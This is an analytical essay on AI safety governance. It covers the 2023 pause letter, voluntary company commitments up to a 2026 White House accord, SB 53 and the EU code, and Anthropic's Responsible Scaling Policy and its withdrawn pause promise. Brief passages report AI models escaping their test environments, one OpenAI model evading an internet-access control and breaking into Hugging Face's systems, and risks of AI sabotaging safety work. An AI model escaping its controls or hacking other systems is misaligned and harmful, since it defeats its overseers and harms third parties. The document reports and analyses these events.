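The 2023 letter was specific enough for companies to refuse. A journalist could ask a lab whether it was training something more powerful than GPT-4, and the lab would have to answer or avoid the question. But "more powerful" was vague, and the institute suggested measuring it by the amount of computation only after critics complained. OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so rivals could not tell exactly what the limit was. Belrose expected labs to get around any such limit by building models that were technically smaller but used their capacity more efficiently.

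The six-month term let every company resume on the same date without a further agreement, but it also let a company wait out the pause without making anything safer. The 2025 conditions avoid that problem and partly answer Amodei's objection, since the prohibition lasts until developers have a safe method. However, they create a dispute about who decides whether the conditions have been met. The statement names no body to judge, for example, whether dissent from ten experts out of a hundred would prevent "broad scientific consensus".

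It is also unclear where the prohibition starts. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the launch announcement says "most". A company might build a system that meets the second definition years before one that meets the first. Even with a single definition, each new model is a small step towards superintelligence, so a developer can sincerely say that its latest model is not the prohibited one.

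The institute said that the statement aimed "to create common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. It can start the kind of cascade Granovetter described, because a politician who privately favours a ban may speak up after seeing how many others do. The statement suits that purpose well because people who disagree about thresholds and dates can still sign it. It would be much less useful to three companies trying to agree on what to stop next week, for whom even the imperfect GPT-4 threshold was a better starting point.

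## AI companies' voluntary promises to governments

No leading AI company paused after the open letter of March 2023, but seven of them made eight safety promises to the White House that July. Companies made more promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 and at the White House in September 2026. The promises were unilateral, since no company made its own conditional on what its rivals did. Most require much less than holding back a dangerous model, so a company could keep them and still release its models on schedule.

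| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later more | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models, protect them from theft and report on them | Publish a framework for managing severe risks | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
| Deadline | Immediate | February 2025 for the frameworks | None announced |
| Who checks | Nobody | Anyone who reads the frameworks | An outside auditor and a board committee |
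| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### The promises of 2023

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the first seven companies to join. Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers with help from outside experts, share information about risks with one another and with governments, pay outsiders who found flaws, and protect their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made sound and images, report publicly on what their models could do, research harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

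The promises were loosely worded. The companies committed to "protecting children", for example, but nobody defined what that meant. The July promises covered only models more powerful than any already available, including GPT-4, so they didn't apply to a new model that only matched existing ones. For the companies that joined in September, the White House extended the promises to any model more powerful than the company's own best one. But it created no way to monitor either group of companies.

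### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. It scores 16 companies on these indicators, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

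The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this promise as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The figures differ only because the text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points, while the detailed table gives it full marks. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept a promise without publicising it scored the same as one that broke it. The low average therefore doesn't show that most companies left their models unguarded. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues accept that describing security measures in detail could weaken them.

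Other scores were too generous. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full credit for marking AI-made sound and images, though half of the 16 had no models that produced either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and at first agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, compared with about half if they had scored at random. They blame much of the disagreement on the promises' vague wording.

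All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Like the governments that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom studied, the companies did best on promises that required little beyond what they already wanted to do. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. The study has no data on what the companies would have done without the promises.

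### A deadline at Seoul

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

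The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed on 21 May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, explaining how it measured severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that point. This is close to the company head's "we will regardless", but each company chose its own limit, much as each country chooses its own target under the Paris Agreement. A company that expected its rivals to be careless could keep its word by setting a limit it was unlikely to reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the thresholds would be settled in France, but the Paris summit ended without common thresholds.

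In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original 16, including Anthropic, whose policy dated from 2023. The six missing from the list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The count of ten is generous because it includes xAI, which had published only a draft covering unspecified future models. The duty has spread since the deadline passed, because IBM and Mistral later signed a European code that requires developers of the most powerful models to have a framework.

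The deadline made it easy to see who was late, but the commitments set no penalty for missing it. Breaches of the vaguer terms were harder to establish. In March 2025 Google let the public use its Gemini 2.5 Pro model some weeks before publishing a safety report on it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority under the Seoul terms to settle the dispute.

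### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had got beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. Earlier that month Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development. The accord does not commit anyone to slow down. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four undertakings:

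- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work, receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

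The third and fourth undertakings partly fix the main weakness of the 2023 promises, which was that nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them. But the auditors report to the company's own board committee, and outsiders may learn little unless the company publishes the findings. The auditors also need a standard to judge against. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, so they will have a large say in how strict their own audits are.

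*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories had already adopted several of these practices, which do not always work. An OpenAI model got around a control meant to keep it off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer could therefore have every safeguard in place and still cause harm. The accord also calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Outsiders can check that part more easily, because the victims may notice a breach themselves.

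Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he announced no way to enforce it. Trump said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused them. Catching them would deal with some of the harm after it happened, but not with a company that skipped its audits.

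The signatories wrote that the measures might eventually make sense as laws or regulations, and committed to following them in the meantime. They and the administration saw the accord differently. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, both called it "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as if it had finished the job, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, whereas Duball wrote that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Duball's account fits better with the vice president's remarks that day that he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as reported by Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

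There is little public evidence of what the companies have done since. In November the accounting firm EY published advice for boards on overseeing AI more actively, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). This advice may help a board that wants to comply, but it doesn't show that any of the six companies has appointed a new auditor or formed a new committee. Two months is also a short time to do either.

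### Whether promises delay law

Critics worry that voluntary promises let governments put off regulation. According to Basu, the accord makes self-regulation Washington's official response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Alex Pascal, who directs an internet research centre at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. Even Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes much of the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

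It is hard to show that the accord delayed a law, because Congress was already struggling to agree on one. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson says that agreement in Congress had been "elusive" and that the technology had overtaken much of Congress's earlier work. He promises further deliberation but does not promise a bill. The accord may still have made inaction easier to defend, since a legislator can now answer calls for regulation by pointing to its six signatures.

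The government's intentions matter more than the wording of the promises. In 2023 the Biden administration presented the companies' promises as a step towards an executive order and legislation. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The law firm DWT predicted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the promises might serve as a framework for later government action. The 2026 accord is similar, but it comes from an administration that prefers not to regulate.

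### Whether law adopts what companies promise

The best support for DWT's prediction comes from California. On 29 September 2025, a year before the accord, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, similar to the public reporting that companies promised in 2023. The law adds duties to report serious safety incidents to the state and to protect employees who raise concerns. A company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary promise about the company's own conduct has therefore become legally enforceable, although the fine is small for a business of this size.

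The order of events is consistent with the idea that laws adopt what companies have already promised, but does not prove that idea. Legislators might have required published frameworks anyway, and some companies may have made promises because they saw regulation coming. The companies' practice may also have limited how much the law demanded. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a tougher California bill that would have required, among other things, that developers be able to shut down their models. The version that passed was closer to what leading developers already did. If legislators look to early promises when writing laws, a weak promise can make the resulting law weaker as well as quicker to pass.

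Making promises enforceable may also make companies promise less. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, people who chose their own contributions promised less but gave more when promises were enforced. By the same logic, SB 53 gives a developer a reason to remove ambitious promises from its framework. Removing them does not necessarily reduce safety, because a modest framework that a company follows may protect people better than an ambitious one that it ignores.

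The influence of the companies' promises is less clear in Europe. Work on the European Union's AI Act began before the first White House promises, and negotiators had agreed on its main terms before the Seoul summit. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements, followed in July 2025. For the most powerful models, it calls for a risk framework, protection against theft, outside evaluation in many cases and reports of serious incidents. Companies had promised versions of most of these things in 2023 or 2024, so the drafters had existing practice to work from.

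Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act behind it is binding and carries fines. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The European Commission has said that companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information than signatories.

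Meta and xAI had both signed the Seoul commitments, and both later signed the 2026 accord. Their objections to the code may have been sincere, and xAI objected mostly to the parts unrelated to safety. Even so, Meta signed three sets of promises that carried no penalty and declined the only set a regulator would check.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for what it called "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write recent and pending state AI laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The same week, members of both parties in the House of Representatives proposed a draft that would turn some existing federal programmes into law but override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing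 equivalent duties, companies would again be answerable in the United States mainly for their voluntary promises.

Unlike the accord, the law gives people a way to bring a complaint against an AI company. Plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, for example, in a California court under a computer fraud statute. They also cite the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that its model acted autonomously. They may lose, but a judge will have to rule on what OpenAI did.

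### Whether weak promises cheapen later ones

Governments accepted new promises despite companies' record on those made in 2023. Five of the six companies that signed the accord had also signed in 2023, and their scores in the study by Wang and colleagues average 71 per cent, compared with 53 per cent overall. Predicting the accord's failure from the overall average would therefore be too pessimistic about this group. But the 2026 promises cover different things, and the study measured what companies disclosed more than what they did.

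The problem that Aumann raised is more serious. A company that means to take audits seriously and one that means to hire a lenient auditor can both sign the accord, since neither risks a penalty. The company head therefore learns almost nothing about her rivals' intentions from their signatures, and they learn almost nothing about hers. Signing the European code is somewhat more informative, because a regulator checks whether signatories keep to it, which makes signing less attractive to a company that plans to ignore it. But signatories also get a lighter administrative burden, which may attract some companies whatever their plans. If she wants her rivals to believe that she will hold back a dangerous model, she could write that promise into the framework that California requires her to follow.

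## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the end of its unilateral pause promise

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It was the first company to publish such a policy, and its main promise did not depend on what rivals did. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, partly because it expected that other developers might continue without strong safeguards. Its position was much like the company head's, because it could hold back its own models but its competitors might not hold back theirs.

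### How the promise worked

Anthropic built the policy from what it calls if-then commitments. If a model could do something dangerous, such as helping people make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need certain safeguards before going further. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could give real help with weapons to people with modest skills and resources. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to say what safeguards a model several generations away would need.

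A promise like this works only if the company notices the danger in time. Anthropic therefore planned to test its models thoroughly after every fourfold increase in their effective computing power, a measure that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It also planned to test after every three months of smaller improvements, an interval it later extended to six months. It initially wanted a sixfold safety margin between the tests and the danger, but it dropped this figure in 2024, saying nobody could yet predict the right margin.

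In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it described the policy in similar terms.

Anthropic never announced a pause under these rules. It put ASL-3 safeguards on its most capable models in May 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it could do so alone and at reasonable cost. Earlier that month, however, it had stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards rather than from a few employees stealing it. The argument may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

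### Escape clauses before 2026

The first version of the policy already included an exception to the promise for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. If AI could help prevent the catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments and explaining its reasons in public as far as possible.

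Version 2.0, published in October 2024, had a much wider exception in a footnote. If another developer reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the existing danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor could trigger this exception, so the promise to pause already depended partly on what rivals did.

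Anthropic could also rewrite the whole policy at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic since writing *We're Not Ready* and led the work on version 3.0, makes both points in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He concedes that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Someone who read only the 2024 announcement would have thought so.

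### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This uncertainty also left Anthropic with a weak case for asking other companies to act.

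The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the dangers by the time the highest levels of safeguards were needed and would help put those safeguards in place, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the highest standards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most determined efforts of the best state hackers is "currently not possible". This example is weaker support than it seems, because even for the whole industry Anthropic recommends only security roughly one level lower on RAND's scale.

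Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the missing levels loosely enough to reach easily, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it listed its own plans and its industry-wide recommendations in separate columns, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For some dangers, the two columns differ less than this suggests. Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry on AI that helps novices make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and on AI that might sabotage the company's safety work. The columns differ more on two more extreme dangers. For weapons that could kill far more people than COVID-19 did, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to resist well-funded expert teams, but it promises only to extend its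 existing ASL-3 protections to more uses. For AI that can do the work of the company's own researchers, it says it cannot guarantee safety by itself. Expected non-compliance therefore weakened Anthropic's commitments where compliance would be most expensive and, if Anthropic is right about the risks, most important.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic kept some of its promises to delay. An appendix to the policy sets out what the company will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. A "highly capable" model here means roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. The last row of the table below is not in the appendix, but it describes the situation the company head expects to face.

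| Situation | What Anthropic promises | A promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
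| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close competitor is careless | Nothing specific | No |

The first promise lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead does. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs four months to show that its model is safe. It would wait and still be two months ahead. If it needed nine months, the promise would lapse before the sixth month, when Anthropic decided that its lead was no longer significant, and it could then release the model without having shown that it was safe.

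The second promise applies only if all the relevant competitors are safe, so a single careless company cancels it. If one of the company head's two rivals were careful and the other reckless, Anthropic's terms would not require her to delay until she was as safe as the careful one. She would only have to make a significant effort to match any much better safeguard she could adopt at similar or lower cost. Dropping the delay makes sense for a weakest-link good, since an attacker can use the reckless company's model anyway. It makes less sense for harms that add up across companies, such as accidents inside each one, because matching the careful rival would still prevent some harm.

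Both promises also stop binding Anthropic when it is uncertain about its competitors, because it has to act only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about them. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not know enough to tell which situation it is in. Under Kennedy's 1963 pledge, by contrast, the United States would refrain from atmospheric tests until another country was seen to conduct one, so a president who knew nothing about Soviet plans was still bound. Anthropic is bound only if it knows that its competitors are either far behind or safe. This difference matters a great deal in AI, where companies can see little of one another's work.

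If every developer adopted the same appendix, they might all fail to act. Three companies with equally good models and equally poor safeguards would each wait for strong evidence that the other two were safe, and none would have promised to go first. The terms can keep companies safe once they all are, but do little to make them safe in the first place.

Anthropic does make some promises about how it will decide in the last situation. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because other companies' models would pose much the same danger, it must say so in a public risk report. It must also compare its safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report. These requirements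 don't prevent a release, but they should make it harder for Anthropic to take part in a dangerous race quietly.

The company head's model is dangerous because it helps with weapons, but it might not be highly capable in this sense. The appendix would then never require her to delay.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind deal with careless rivals

Anthropic's two main competitors had clauses about rivals in their own frameworks before version 3.0. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

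Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not say how many others had to do so, how similar their measures had to be, or what it would do if they refused.

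| | What applies if nothing is known about rivals | What releases the company | What it must do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Full safeguards | A rival at or near a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Admit the overall risk and press for regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Full safeguards | A confirmed release by a rival without comparable safeguards | Announce the change and stay safer than that rival |
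| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Unclear | Possibly, others' failure to adopt similar measures | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | The company's own plans, with no promise to delay | No release needed | Report the risk and explain the decision |

OpenAI's terms are the most useful to a rival trying to predict what it will do. Its safeguards stay in place until another developer has released a dangerous model, and a forecast of such a release is not enough to change them. However, the terms leave room for a company to drop from very strong safeguards to ones slightly better than the worst in the industry, because it would still be safer than the rival whose release freed it from its promise.

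Clauses of this kind rely on the idea that one more unsafe model adds little risk once another is available. That can be true of each company and still mislead about their combined effect. In the company head's figures, each of the three companies adds only one point of risk if the other two release, but the risk falls by nine points if all three hold back. OpenAI's requirement that a rival has already released its model prevents the worst version of this mistake, where each company lowers its safeguards because it expects the others to.

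### Later versions and the threshold of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current. The three competitor situations have not changed. In April, Anthropic added that these situations did not rule out caution in other cases, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where it had not promised to pause. It called this mostly a clarification. A rival could not rely on the statement, but it contradicts the reading of version 3.0 as a decision never to pause alone.

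Two of the revisions slightly changed how outsiders and insiders can check the company. In April the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic had promised to show completely unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but in July it changed this to at least 200 employees.

It also redefined the threshold for highly capable models, which must be met before the promises to delay can apply. Under Version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part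 to automated research. If AI used to improve ninefold each year, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold improvement each year, since two years at the old pace would give nine times nine.

Under the July wording, AI tools do not cross the threshold if they only keep progress at its old pace. This holds even if progress would have slowed to a third of that pace without the tools, so that AI has made research three times as fast. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives no particular reason to expect a runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to catch.

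METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says that METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, while Anthropic had said publicly only that the factor was below 2. Most of the relevant researchers in both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

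On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Acting on a forecast is also reasonable, because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research that caused it has been done. But Anthropic has not published enough of the forecast for outsiders to check it.

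Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything, because both promises to delay also depend on competitors. It did trigger other plans, such as keeping central records of all important AI development and using AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft. Anthropic must also get an external review of any risk report that covers highly capable models and has significant redactions.

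Under version 2.2, by contrast, a model that dramatically accelerated AI development would have needed stronger safeguards before Anthropic could go further. Anthropic may have been more willing to admit that it had met the threshold because so little followed from it, and an honest warning is useful. Alternatively, it may have kept the warning but removed the requirement that could have slowed it down.

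### Does a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic's case for version 3.0 depends on the claim that one company's pause could do more harm than good. That claim is true only if certain facts hold, and Anthropic mostly asserts those facts or leaves them out.

Suppose the total risk is 10 per cent, and the company head can remove two percentage points by holding her model back, because attackers can't use it. If her company then loses staff, money and influence, its safety research suffers and a less careful company takes the lead. She should still hold the model back if those losses add one point, since the total risk falls to 9 per cent, but not if they add three, since it rises to 11. The argument for releasing the model therefore requires that pausing add more risk than it removes.

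The strength of the argument depends first on how close the race is, and it is strongest for a company that is level with its rivals. A company with a long lead can pause and still be in front afterwards, which is why Anthropic promises to delay in that case. A company that is far behind hardly affects who leads, so its pause does little harm of this kind, though it may do little good either.

The rivals must also be less careful than the company head, and she is a poor judge of that. If they are just as careful, which of them leads makes no difference to safety. They also might not carry on at the same speed when she stops, since a competitor's absence can make a race less urgent. In Gan's model of three competing labs, the rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how much the prize is worth to them.

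The effect on safety research depends on what the company pauses. If it delays only the public release of a model, its researchers can keep studying that model. If it stops training, they can still study the current model but not the next one. Amodei complained about the pause proposed in 2023 that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. That is a good argument for access to strong models, but a weaker one for training the next model immediately.

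Losing revenue could hurt research more, but perhaps not quickly in Anthropic's case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's share filing that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. It could presumably pay its safety researchers through a pause of several months. But it has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, which it cannot do without rapid growth, so the company has itself made pausing harder.

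The length of the pause also matters. These losses are all small over a few weeks and large over several years, and the security measures that worried Karnofsky might have taken years. Anthropic's argument is therefore quite good against an unconditional promise to wait however long it takes, but it doesn't show that a company should promise no delay at all when a close rival is careless. The company head could, for example, promise to wait for up to three months, or until a named rival had released a comparable model. In November 2026 Anthropic showed that short delays are possible by putting off training its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

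Anthropic said in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Two and a half years after promising to pause unilaterally, it withdrew the promise based on a forecast, before anyone could see what effect such a pause would have.

### The dispute over the broken promise

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Amodei unintentionally supplies some evidence for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. A researcher who turned down another job in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to pause if necessary cannot easily reverse that decision. Regulators and campaigners may also have treated Anthropic more gently because of the promise, though it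 is harder to know what they would otherwise have done.

The escape clauses are only a partial answer. They gave careful readers fair warning that Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a rival behaved dangerously. But no rival had yet triggered a clause, so Anthropic did not use one and instead replaced the whole arrangement. Anthropic knew in 2023 that its competitors might not follow. Hobbes would have had little sympathy with its decision, since he thought that a fault could cancel an agreement only if it would have been enough to prevent it.

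Anthropic did at least change the policy openly, and before the promise required it to pause. That is better than secretly breaking a commitment, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention, or abandoning one as soon as it becomes hard to keep. Changing the policy early gave people time to adjust, including employees who wanted to leave.

A second criticism is that a rule does not bind anyone if its author can rewrite it. Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the basic principle of version 3.0's design. Anthropic says the public goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments". In Fearon's terms, the policy tied Anthropic's hands only as far as customers, employees or regulators would punish it for abandoning its commitments. California now fines large developers that break their own published frameworks, but Anthropic handles that law in a separate compliance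 document, so a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

Softer goals can still be useful. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards as effectively as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for discovering such flaws. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties run over the previous months. The company judged its own success, and the goal never required it to give up a product. Still, the goal was specific, useful and met early, unlike many of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023.

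Karnofsky and others who defend the change reply that companies' own policies were always meant to lead to regulation, not replace it. Anthropic's original plan is good evidence for this. The company expected to act first when it reached a threshold, then use what it had learned to persuade other companies and governments. On this view, the promise to pause was partly a bet that the law would catch up, and keeping the promise when the law did not would have punished one company for the failure of others. Defenders add that, since the first policies appeared, people had discussed clauses that would release a company from its commitments if its rivals were careless.

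They also think promising too much causes problems. A company that must stop at a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it, or to choose a convenient definition of adequate safeguards. Staff may spend months meeting the letter of an old rule when other work would reduce more risk. The narrowing of ASL-3 security in May 2025 suggests this worry is realistic, though it is also an example one would expect critics to cite.

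GovAI cautiously sides with the defenders. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also values the roadmap and the risk reports for informing the public, even though most of the information comes from Anthropic. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements. It thinks whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

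That judgement assumes that Anthropic would not have kept the old promise. If it would not have, withdrawing the promise was right, for the same reason that the unreliable professor should decline to review the student's paper. But the company is predicting its own conduct as well as its rivals', and it should not get full credit for honesty about a failure it could have chosen to avoid.

Critics also argue that a company that blames competition for its choices ought to campaign harder than anyone for rules that bind its competitors. Anthropic has accepted something like this duty, which Hobbes would have insisted on, by recommending stronger safeguards than it will adopt alone. In the policy, it promises to advance its recommendations by setting an example, solving technical problems and lobbying. The quality of that lobbying is disputed. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill leaked in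 the autumn of 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei has since published a more ambitious outline for legislation. A good test of Anthropic's sincerity would be whether it supports strict rules written by someone else, including ones that would burden it more than its rivals.

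### The race to the top

Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise are in tension with its theory of how to influence its rivals, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Under this theory, a company that builds AI carefully can publish safety methods for others to copy, attract talented people who care about safety, and show the public what to expect of every AI company. Its competitors then improve because they want the same staff and customers. Amodei tells candidates who accept a job to let the companies they rejected know which practice decided their choice. Amodei reports that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

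Anthropic's main evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Some companies have also built filters like Anthropic's to block questions about biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later required frameworks of the same general type.

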